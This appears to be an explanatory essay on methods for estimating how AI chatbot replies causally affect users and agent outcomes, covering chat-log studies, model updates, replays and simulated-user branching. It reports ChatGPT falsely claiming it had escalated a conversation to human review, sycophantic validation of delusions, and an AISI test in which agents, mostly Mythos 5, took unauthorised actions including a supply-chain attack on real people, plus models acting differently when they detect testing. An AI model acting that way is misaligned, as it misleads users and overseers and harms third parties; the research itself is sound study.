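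At the end of the episode, after Brooks had realised what was happening, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally. When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also flagged the conversation manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged anything.

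The transcript shows the exact words and their order. It also shows that ChatGPT had Brooks's distress and his direct question in its input when it repeated the false claim. But the transcript alone doesn't prove that the claim was false. Adler had to ask OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT has no such functions. A transcript may also differ from what the model received. It may omit the system prompt and stored memory, and in a very long conversation the earliest messages may no longer fit into the model's input.

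The transcript doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Brooks later wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. An honest answer from ChatGPT might have led him to do so sooner, or he might have written at the same time anyway. Estimating the effect of the whole month is much harder, because it would require knowing how Brooks would have fared with a more sceptical assistant. Reading more carefully doesn't help, since all million words come from the one course the conversation took.

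In the running example, the assistant agreed with 450 committed users, and 225 of them then went ahead with their drastic decision. In each of those 225 transcripts, the agreement looks like the cause. Yet about 180 of the 450 would still have gone ahead if the assistant had questioned them all instead. The transcripts don't show which ones, and estimating the chance that a reply was a necessary cause in one person's case requires further assumptions. Journalists and courts are also unlikely to hear from the other 225, who got the same agreement but did not go ahead.

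### What large chat logs add

The strongest recent study of this kind concerns refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, asked whether users leave when a model declines their first request, measured by whether they sent another message. The data covered 15 models and came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real conversations. Because replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases using a doubly robust estimator, estimating the chance of a refusal from the content of the user's message and its risk score.

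The adjustment changed the estimates a lot for some models. Before adjustment, users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. The adjusted figure was 3 points, with an interval that included zero. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies, and they also get most of the refusals. Seven of the 13 model and dataset combinations with precise enough estimates showed a significant drop in the share of users who continued, ranging from 2.9 to 17.4 points.

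For GPT-3.5-Turbo, refusals appeared to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. This would have been statistically significant if every conversation had come from a different person, but after Kireyev accounted for repeated users, the confidence interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2 points. Most non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the refused request, so a few persistent people probably produced much of the apparent effect.

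Kireyev can't rule out hidden differences between the conversations, but calculates how large they would have to be. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden trait would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. To see what such a threshold means, recall the variation of the running example in which some committed users had mentioned small children. The trait changed the odds of a question by a factor of

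(30 ÷ 90) ÷ (20 ÷ 360) = 6

and this was enough to produce a 10-point effect where none existed. A threshold of 3 would not have protected against it. It is more reassuring for a model's first reply, since at that point the model has little to respond to except the message that Kireyev adjusted for.

By the ninth turn, the conversation histories have diverged, and Kireyev's method does not try to compare them. The method also needs models that refuse only some of the time. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of risky requests, often so predictably that Kireyev could not estimate the effect precisely. Continuing to chat is an ambiguous outcome here too, since it may be a good result when a user gives up after failing to get dangerous instructions.

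Two studies look at far more serious outcomes but have much weaker designs. Both use logs from essentially the same 19 people, who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages, then predicted how many messages remained in a conversation after each type. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

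Moore and colleagues allowed for repeated messages from the same person when they calculated the uncertainty, but otherwise adjusted only for a message's relative position in the conversation. This adjustment is weak because the number of messages remaining equals the total length multiplied by the fraction still to come. With relative position held fixed, the analysis mostly compares long conversations with short ones. It can't show whether romantic messages prolong a conversation or appear because the conversation is already long. The researchers describe their results as correlations.

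Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, made better use of the order of messages. They tested whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own past messages predict. This is known as Granger causality, although it is a form of prediction and doesn't establish a cause. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds(user's next message endorses a delusion) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

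where z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ that of the user's own. Each message's influence fades over later turns. Every user has a separate baseline α and separate values of β, which accounts for some people being more prone to delusions throughout.

Leaving out the chatbot's influence made the statistical model fit much worse. On average, that influence raised the log-odds by 0.38, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. The chatbot's earlier messages were more strongly associated with its own later ones, with an average log-odds increase of 1.09, or about three times the odds. This suggests that effects passing through the chatbot's own later messages may matter a great deal in such conversations.

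But the same pattern could partly arise even if the chatbot had no influence on the user. The automatic labels missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If a chatbot merely echoes its user, its reply can reveal a delusion that the label on the user's message missed, and so help predict the user's next delusional message. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free and that unobserved causes could distort the results.

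### Did the user draw out the reply?

The main objection to all this evidence is that vulnerable users elicit the replies that people later blame for their condition. Someone who is becoming delusional writes increasingly delusional messages, the chatbot goes along with them, and the illness takes the course it would have taken anyway. Mehta and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, noting that radio and television have long shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Contradicting the delusion, the obvious alternative reply, often doesn't work either.

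Good evidence supports the first part of the objection. Moore and colleagues found that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead someone to hand over personal judgments and decisions to the AI. These were more common among users who showed signs of vulnerability, and users often sought the validation they received. Even a reply the user asked for can make a bad situation worse.

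Randomised evidence can look quite different from the correlations. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Because the trial did not randomise usage, heavy use might still be harmful, but the same correlation would appear if lonely people used chatbots more.

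One answer to the objection is to compare each user with themselves. Suppose the outcome for user i at time t is

Y_it = u_i + βA_it + e_it

where A_it is 1 if the assistant agreed, u_i covers everything stable about the user, and e_it covers everything that changes. Subtracting one time from another gives

Y_i2 − Y_i1 = β(A_i2 − A_i1) + (e_i2 − e_i1)

and u_i disappears. A long-standing illness can no longer bias the comparison, but a bad week still can. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) has this difficulty. It follows the Reddit histories of 3,451 users of the companion app Replika for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum. People may turn to a companion because their lives have just got worse. The approach also can't be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as a suicide.

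### Sudden changes to a model

A better approach is to study a change whose timing users did not choose. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika abruptly removed erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject". In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared posts in users' online community before and after the update. They concluded that the update had caused reactions like those of people who lose a partner, including mourning and worse mental health.

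Existing illness does not easily explain reactions that followed the update so closely. However, the posts come only from people who chose to post, and moderators had started posting links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have prompted more discussion of mental health. The update also changed every reply on the subject, so the result reflects the loss of a feature, and for some users a relationship, more than the effect of one cold reply.

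Researchers can use a comparison group to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, when a US export control directive cut off every customer. The study compares developers before, during and after the suspension with developers who had never used the model. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The study measured how much of the developers' proposed code other people accepted, but the design would work equally well for measuring effects on users' wellbeing.

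Suppose a company replaces the assistant in the running example with one that always questions users at turn nine. The share who act falls from 32 to 23 per cent. Meanwhile, it falls from 30 to 28 per cent among users of another assistant that has not changed. The estimated effect is

(23 − 32) − (28 − 30) = −7 points

As before, this is the effect of changing the policy. Dividing it by the fall in agreement, from 70 per cent of users to none, gives the effect of agreement itself: 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 points. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It is valid only if the update affected the outcome solely by changing that one reply. Real updates also alter tone, length and every later turn, so they can seldom isolate the effect of a single reply.

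Users may react to the change of model as well as to the new replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that after GPT-5 was released in August 2025, many people complained that it had forgotten the rapport they had built with GPT-4o. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that results can also depend on what users learned from the previous model, such as which tasks to avoid, and that early reactions may not last. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording more, but they had chosen to switch, which further weakens the comparison.

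Forced changes can involve unusual users too. Shortly before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. These users were probably among the most attached to the model, and they had notice of its retirement.

An earlier episode looks more useful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an extremely sycophantic update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). If users' wellbeing worsened when the update arrived and recovered after its withdrawal, a gradual trend would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could check for this pattern by following the same users through both changes, but no such study appears to have been published. Because the update was so brief, such a study would mainly detect effects that appear quickly.

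## Replays that change one reply and keep the rest of the record

Anyone with access to the model behind a finished conversation can have it write part of that conversation again. In a replay, the researcher keeps the history up to a chosen turn and swaps the AI's reply for a different one. The model then gets the user's next recorded message and writes a new answer to it, then gets the message after that, and so on to the end. If S is a score for how the conversation turned out and r stands for the user's recorded messages after the change, the estimated effect is

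S(h, a′, r) − S(h, a, r)

Both versions of the conversation have the same user and history, so differences between users can't bias the comparison, as they can in an observational study. Replays also take few resources. Because nobody acts on the new replies, researchers can try ones that would be wrong to send. But a replay needs the same version of the model and all its original input, and the rest of the record stays the same whatever the new reply is.

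### Turn Surgery

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, call their version of this procedure Turn Surgery. They tested five models on 627 tasks that a computer can score, such as solving a maths problem or querying a database. Each model did the tasks both with the complete instruction given at once and with a simulated user revealing it piece by piece over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores were 0.14 to 0.22 lower when the instruction came in pieces.

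Li and colleagues tested whether the models' own earlier replies were partly responsible for conversations going wrong. They looked for conversations that had gone wrong on tasks the model could do. On pass-or-fail tasks, the model had to have passed with the complete instruction and failed in the conversation. On the others, its score had to be at least 0.10 lower in the conversation. They found 977 such conversations and selected 237, spread across models and tasks. In each, they replaced one AI reply with "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest, doing this separately for every reply except the last. This produced 1,440 usable branches, about six per conversation.

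In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 per cent), at least one replacement raised the final score. The average gain was 0.148 (interval 0.116 to 0.180). Of the 157 conversations with pass-or-fail tasks, 76 contained a reply whose replacement turned the failure into a success.

With each conversation given equal weight, 57.6 per cent of individual replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5 per cent raised it and 10.8 per cent lowered it. Two-thirds of the conversations with a helpful replacement had more than one, which makes it hard to attribute a poor score to a single reply. The influential replies were not concentrated near the end, and the number of turns between a reply and the final request had almost no correlation with the effect of replacing it.

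### Why failures improve on a rerun

Li and colleagues selected these conversations because they had failed, and some would have gone better the second time without any change. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks. It has a 90 per cent chance of success on half of them and a 40 per cent chance on the other half. It will fail about 50 of the easier tasks and 300 of the harder ones. If it tries those 350 again, it should succeed on

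50 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.4 = 165

or 47 per cent. A researcher who had changed one irrelevant word in each conversation might credit the change with all 165 successes.

Testing many replies in the same conversation makes this worse. If each of six branches independently had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, 47 per cent of failed conversations would have at least one successful branch. This is close to the 48 per cent that Li and colleagues found on pass-or-fail tasks. Branches of the same conversation probably don't succeed by luck independently, but the example shows why "at least one helpful change" is a weak standard.

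Results varied between runs even at temperature zero. The replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations was run twice more. In 43 of the 60, the replacement had the same effect in all three runs, whether it helped, hurt or did nothing.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of conversations matters. In both successful and failed conversations, they replaced all the earlier AI replies at once and had the model regenerate only its final answer. Among pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures (51 per cent) became successes. But 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so the overall success rate rose by only 5.6 percentage points.

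The remedy is an unedited-replay control, a branch that keeps the original reply and regenerates everything after it. Luck then affects both branches equally. Li and colleagues ran this control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Branches with a replaced reply scored 0.085 higher than the controls (interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 pairs, the edited branch did better in 57, the same in 127 and worse in 35. If the edits had no effect, improvements and declines would be about equally common, so the surplus of 22 improvements is better evidence of an effect than the total of 57.

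| What the model saw | Compared with | Conversations | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply replaced | The recorded result | 237 failures, five models | 0.148 |
| One reply replaced | An unedited replay | 40 from Qwen3-14B | 0.085 |
| All earlier replies replaced | The recorded result | 2,973, not selected for failure | 0.027 |
| All earlier replies replaced | An unedited replay | The same 40 from Qwen3-14B | 0.358 |

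We can't subtract 0.085 from 0.148 to find how much of the original gain was luck, because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. The selected conversations also aren't typical, and an unedited replay doesn't correct for that. Li and colleagues chose cases in which the model could do the task but failed in conversation, where we would expect its earlier replies to do the most damage. The small gain in the third row is a better estimate of what would happen if a company removed old replies from every conversation. Those results varied widely by task, with scores rising by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and falling by 0.133 on coding tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work.

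Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the history, so Li and colleagues tested filler with as many words as the original replies. On 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short one. History length therefore does not seem to explain the result, although they matched the number of words, not the number of tokens the model processes.

They also examined the internal state of Qwen3-14B. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, they found that helpful replacements changed this state at later user messages slightly more than ineffective ones did. When they restored part of the original state to see whether the benefit would disappear, the results were too uncertain to show that these internal changes caused the improvement.

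Using "Acknowledged" as the replacement limits what the study measures. In the running example, it would estimate the effect of agreeing with the user compared with saying almost nothing. Estimating the effect of agreeing rather than questioning would require a replay that inserts a question.

### A user who never reacts

Because the recorded messages never change, replays leave out the user-response path, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

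The omission can remove an entire effect. Suppose that 75 per cent of committed users write a firm message after the assistant agrees with them, compared with 50 per cent after it questions them. Suppose also that 60 per cent of users who write a firm message go ahead with the decision, compared with 20 per cent of those who write a hesitant one, whatever the assistant said. Then the shares who act are

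after agreement: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

after a question: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40%

For committed users in the running example, all 10 points of the effect come from the change in what they write next. A replay holds that message fixed, so it would show no effect even if the researcher could predict perfectly who would act after each kind of message.

Replays can also err in the other direction, by exaggerating harm. If a researcher inserts a reply with a factual mistake, the recorded user will never object to it, though a real one might have corrected it at once. Some replays also stop making sense. The recorded user's "thanks, I needed to hear that" might follow a question about how they plan to pay the rent, and the model's later replies may partly reflect that mismatch.

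These problems are smaller when the user's messages hardly depend on the replies, such as when someone pastes in a list of instructions prepared in advance. Li and colleagues' tasks were fairly close to this because the simulated user was revealing a fixed instruction, although it chose and worded each piece in light of the conversation. In conversations about a breakup or a delusion, the user's messages depend much more on the replies. To include the user's reaction, researchers need continuations in which a person or simulated user answers the new reply.

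A replay also can't measure what users do after the conversation. For example, it can show that the assistant's later replies become more agreeable, but not whether more users resign.

### Replaying one message from a real conversation

Stopping the replay before the user has to respond again avoids the mismatch. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* to follow up a study of what people learn from an AI assistant. Participants solved a board-game puzzle with the assistant's help and then tried similar puzzles without it. The Connect Four study had 139 participants and the Othello study had 111. Another 100 people played Othello without any help.

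In Othello, people who more often explained their thinking to the assistant did better on the later puzzles (correlation 0.36), and those who more often asked it for the next move did worse (−0.22). While the assistant was available, however, people who asked for moves more often did better (0.375). Later scores were also higher when the assistant had more often described the state of the board (0.23) and lower when it had more often given the answer (−0.24).

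None of these correlations shows that a different reply would have helped someone learn. People who explain their thinking may pay closer attention to the board. Li, Bianchi and colleagues adjusted for participants' self-rated skill, whether their first unaided move was correct and their confidence in that move, and the association with thinking aloud hardly changed. But these measures did not predict the later scores of people who had no assistant, so they were probably too crude to rule out differences in ability.

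The researchers changed one thing in a participant's message and kept the earlier conversation, the board and the assistant's instructions the same. They had the assistant answer both the edited message and the original, which served as the control. One type of edit changed a question about the next move into a question about the previous one. Another took a message that proposed a move and asked whether it was good, and changed it to ask the assistant to choose a move. The table gives the share of replies that described the board or supplied the answer, before and after the edit.

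| Assistant | Describes the board, when asked about the last move instead of the next | Gives the answer, when asked to choose instead of to check a move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

All four models' replies changed in the same direction, though by very different amounts. This is good evidence that the form of a user's message affects the next reply, so some of the association between replies and later performance may come from the user. It is not very surprising that asking for an answer produces more answers. The researchers did not test the behaviour with the strongest correlation, because neither type of edit added or removed an explanation of the participant's thinking. The replays also stopped after one reply and did not measure learning, and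 Li, Bianchi and colleagues limit their causal claim accordingly.

They had first tried the more ambitious approach of simulating whole participants with language models. The simulated players had varied personalities, could view the board and make moves, and consulted the assistant as people had. The researchers gave the simulated players 14 examples of real messages, which raised a measure of stylistic similarity to human writing from 0.88 to 0.97. They collected 270 conversations this way.

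The simulated players wrote like the participants but affected the assistant differently. When a person thought aloud, the behaviour that most interested Li, Bianchi and colleagues, the odds that the assistant would give the answer were less than half as high (odds ratio 0.44). When a simulated player did so, the odds more than doubled (2.22), so relying on the simulations would have given the wrong direction for the effect. The researchers suggest that the simulated players named specific squares more often and tended to do several things in one message. They gave up on simulating whole participants and edited real messages instead.

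### Software agents in restorable surroundings

Replays are more reliable when no human is involved. A software agent takes actions such as searching a database or sending an email, and its environment responds. If that environment is a computer program, researchers can restore it to its exact state before any action and try a different one. The program then responds to the new action, whereas a recorded user's messages would stay the same.

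*ReplayRCA*, a test by Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, uses this to check whether AI models can find the mistake that made an agent fail. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A second model reads the full record of a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there. The score is

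repair = (successes after the new action ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

with five continuations for each action. The subtracted term is an unedited-replay control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo.

They also tried to exclude failures caused by bad luck. An agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They then restarted each failed run five times from just before its first irreversible action, keeping the original action, and dropped the run if more than one restart succeeded. For the 62 remaining failures, an average of only 3.5 per cent of restarts succeeded.

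Even so, restarting these runs at a random step with the original action led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where the agent restarts, so the control has to start from the same step as the edit. In one of the 62 failures, for example, the agent had worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an email that did not meet the requirements.

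| Proposed change | Step | Successes after change | Successes with original action | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email (Grok 4.7 and six other models) | 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up an order (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5) | 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change a refund (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Restarting at step 42 lets the agent write the email again, whereas restarting at step 43 keeps the faulty one. This probably explains why the agent often recovered without help from step 42. Without a control, a harmless but useless change proposed by a model at that step would have appeared to succeed 60 per cent of the time.

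Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair score of the 13 models across all 62 failures, at 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair, perhaps because they involved several independent mistakes. With only five continuations per action, chance can shift the score for a single failure by 30 points or more, so the averages are much more trustworthy than any single score.

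A successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy might fix the run, and so might correcting the amount. Similarly, in some Turn Surgery conversations, several replacements helped. Dividing credit between steps that interact requires additional methods, such as Causal Agent Replay.

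Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for testing the change. In 87 per cent of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. No other model agreed with the majority as often, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on actual repairs.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could step in during a run. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs averaged 45.2 points with hindsight and 30.6 live. In live runs, it often intervened early by making the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. Three other models showed no clear difference between repairing with hindsight and repairing live.

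The results come from one simulated workplace, and one agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting. Raising that setting increased Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points, so its last place is weak evidence of what it can do.

### Would the agent ever have acted differently?

A replay can insert any reply, including one the assistant would never have given. If the assistant sometimes questions committed users, a replay can estimate how much difference it made that the assistant happened to agree this time. If it never questions them, there is no overlap between the inserted reply and its usual behavior, so the replay estimates what would happen under a different policy. That estimate may help a company improve its assistant, but it doesn't describe ordinary variation in the current one's behavior.

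He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, check for this directly. Their agents search a body of code for the files that need changing to fix a reported problem. The researchers restart an agent several times from exactly the same history and record its next action. They summarise the variation as

H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of restarts in which the agent takes action c. H is zero if it does the same thing every time. When the actions vary, the researchers can use the agent's own choices to estimate the effect of a step. When they don't, the researchers insert a different action, carry it out for real and label the result as an effect under an altered policy.

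The agent varied its action at 5 of 10 points checked, spread over three runs. Within a single run, it could be predictable at one step and variable at the next. Researchers therefore can't assume overlap, but ten points are far too few to estimate how often it fails. Each check also used only four to six restarts, so an action that never appeared may still be possible. In the running example, the assistant questions committed users 10 per cent of the time. Four restarts would miss this behaviour in 66 per cent of checks, and six would miss it in 53 per cent.

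The full study shows how hard it is to measure the effects of individual steps. He and colleagues used 1,901 replayed continuations to estimate the effects of 190 steps in 38 runs. About 5 per cent of the estimated effects were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the variation they could explain was between tasks rather than between steps within a task.

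This doesn't contradict Canale and Soulis, who averaged over dozens of reliable failures and used steps that a model had picked out as important. He et al. tested five evenly spaced points in each run, whether or not anything important happened there. They used eight continuations for each estimate, in agents that usually found the right files. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sample-size formula for trials implies that eight continuations per version can reliably detect only a difference of nearly 60 percentage points or more. Researchers can run thousands of replays, but a convincing estimate for one ordinary step may still need hundreds.

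He and colleagues also tested judge models, which read the record and pick the step most responsible for the result. A judge given the first 60 per cent of a run, without the outcome, picked a step about a fifth of the way through on average. Given the whole run and its outcome, the same judge picked a step three-quarters of the way through on average. Its pick moved later in 59 of 70 runs.

He and colleagues attribute the shift to bias from seeing what happened after the step. Part of the shift would occur without bias, because a judge can't blame a step it hasn't seen. But if a judge picked steps at random, seeing the rest of the run would move the average pick by only about 20 per cent of the run's length, and the actual shift was 54 per cent. The experiment revealed the later steps and the outcome together, so it can't show which influenced the judge more. The result is still a good reason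 to distrust a judge model that reads a whole conversation and names the reply that caused the harm.

### Explaining a real incident

Replays could also help explain why an agent did something harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has investigated such a case in one of its own tests, which, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), gave AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. In July 2026, AISI discovered that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unauthorised actions.

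In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people's systems rely on). One possible explanation is that the model mistook a real person for part of the exercise. A researcher could test this by restarting the run from just before the attack, adding a statement that the target is a real person with no connection to the test, and comparing the attack rate with that of unedited replays. A lower rate would suggest a misunderstanding, and an unchanged rate would be evidence against one.

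Such an edit would change the information given to the model, so the result would be evidence about what caused the model's behaviour, not about how any one action affected the people it targeted.

The replays would also have to run without access to the real internet, where they could harm someone again. A model that detects this restriction may infer that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason alone.

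## Branching conversations with simulated users

In Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues replayed the user's recorded messages, so the result left out any change in what the user would have said. Branching replaces those messages with a simulated user, a language model that reads the changed conversation and writes the user's next message. Researchers can continue the conversation for as many turns as they want and repeat it as often as the budget allows. Like a replay, branching can test replies that would be wrong to send to a real person. But its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one, which researchers can establish only by comparing it with real people.

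### The calculation

1. Take a history, h, that ends with a user message.
2. Add one of the two replies, a or a′.
3. Let the simulated user write the next message and the model answer it, and repeat this for a fixed number of turns, called the window.
4. Score the result.
5. Do this K times for each reply, average the scores and subtract.
6. Repeat with other histories and average the differences.

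If S(hᵢ, a, k) is the score of the kth continuation after reply a in conversation i, the estimate for that conversation is

Dᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ S(hᵢ, a, k) − (1/K) Σₖ S(hᵢ, a′, k)

and the overall estimate is the average of Dᵢ over all n conversations. When a is the reply that the model originally sent, its branches serve as the unedited-replay control.

In the running example, committed users wrote a firm message 75 per cent of the time after agreement and 50 per cent after a question. They went ahead 60 per cent of the time after a firm message and 20 per cent after a hesitant one. Branching would find the correct 10-point effect if the simulated user wrote firm messages at the same rates. But suppose the simulated user is too impressionable and writes a firm message 90 per cent of the time after agreement and 40 per cent after a question. Then

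after agreement: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

after a question: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

The estimated effect is 20 points, twice the true effect, and running more branches would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The researcher also needs to get the 60 and 20 per cent figures from real people, because simulated users don't have real jobs and so can't resign.

### Branches, conversations and turns

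Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests in which a model answers each question several times. The same reasoning applies to branching, with conversations in place of questions:

variance of the estimate = [V + (σₐ² + σₐ′²) ÷ K] ÷ n

V measures how much the true effect differs between conversations. The two σ² terms, one for each reply, measure how much the scores vary between branches of the same conversation. Extra branches reduce only this second source of variation.

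Suppose every committed user has a 40 per cent chance of acting after a question. Agreement raises this to 50 per cent on average, but the effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Conversations | Branches per reply | Continuations per reply in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |
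| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.2 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.0 point |

With only 100 conversations, even unlimited branches could not bring the standard error below 1.5 points. A researcher who wants the average effect should therefore add conversations before adding branches. A researcher studying one particular conversation can only add branches, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect takes about 385 for each reply, by the sample-size formula for trials.

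A common mistake is to count every branch as an independent observation. In the third row of the table, this would give a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 1.8. Miller gives the example of a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, where the standard error was 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without. Conversations can be related in the same way, for instance if several use the same simulated personality. Lowering the temperature to make the branches agree does not solve the problem, because it changes the behaviour under study.

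The window has to be long enough for the effect to appear, but longer windows take more compute and let the simulated user's mistakes build up. With 500 conversations, ten branches per reply and a window of five turns, the two models produce 50,000 turns between them.

Researchers can avoid some of this computation by storing the state of a conversation and restarting from there. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, do this with customer-service agents. Before each user message, they save the history, the state of the agent's tools and the simulated user's own instructions. On a set of airline tasks, four full conversations per task used 715,000 tokens, while two full conversations plus two branches used 658,000. Both methods exposed failures in 40 tasks.

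Their branches change the user's message, though, and let the agent write its own reply. Each branch uses whichever of three candidate messages is least like the original. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the failure rate among these branches doesn't show how often the agent would fail with ordinary users.

### Keeping the future out of the user's instructions

A researcher who wants the simulated user to resemble a particular person might give it a summary of that person's recorded conversation. A summary of the whole conversation includes what happened after the split. A simulated user told that it ends up resigning will tend to resign on both branches, and the estimated effect will shrink towards zero.

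*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem it calls look-ahead bias, using the example of a shopping assistant that can recommend one of two products. Customers buy the first product 80 per cent of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20 per cent of the time. In the recorded conversations, the assistant recommended each equally often, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. Researchers label each conversation by whether the customer bought something and train a simulated customer to act according to its label. They then test a new assistant that always recommends the first product. It should make a sale 80 per cent of the time, but the simulation still gives 50 per cent if each label is used as often as it appeared in the recorded conversations.

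The simplest remedy is to specify only traits that the user had before the conversation, such as impatience. Another is to update a description of the user's mood and goals at each turn, based only on the conversation so far. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the second remedy with shopping assistants that their simulators had not been trained with. With a very terse assistant, the rate of negative sentiment among real customers was 11.9 per cent. The rate was 26.8 per cent for a simulator with a fixed description taken from whole conversations, 18.2 per cent for one with an updated description, and 12.2 per cent for one with an updated description that was also trained with the assistant's instructions. When branching from a recorded conversation, the safe approach is to describe the user using only the messages before the split.

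### Training a model on simulated futures

The branching calculation can also be used to train a model. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, wanted an assistant that asks useful questions instead of guessing what the user means. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to prefer replies that lead to better conversations. For a candidate reply m, a history h and a user with goal g, the reward is

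MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, future | g)]

R combines task success with a judge model's score for how well the assistant engages the user, minus a length penalty. The estimated one-turn effect on R is the difference between the rewards of two candidate replies. Wu and colleagues relate this to front-door adjustment, a technique for dealing with hidden confounding. Branching doesn't require this adjustment because the researcher sets the reply directly.

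One of their examples shows why later turns matter. A user requests a function that splits a text file into words. The assistant can either write code based on several unstated assumptions or ask what the user wants. If the replies are scored immediately for correct code, both get zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Two turns later, the question has led to a correct solution and scores much higher.

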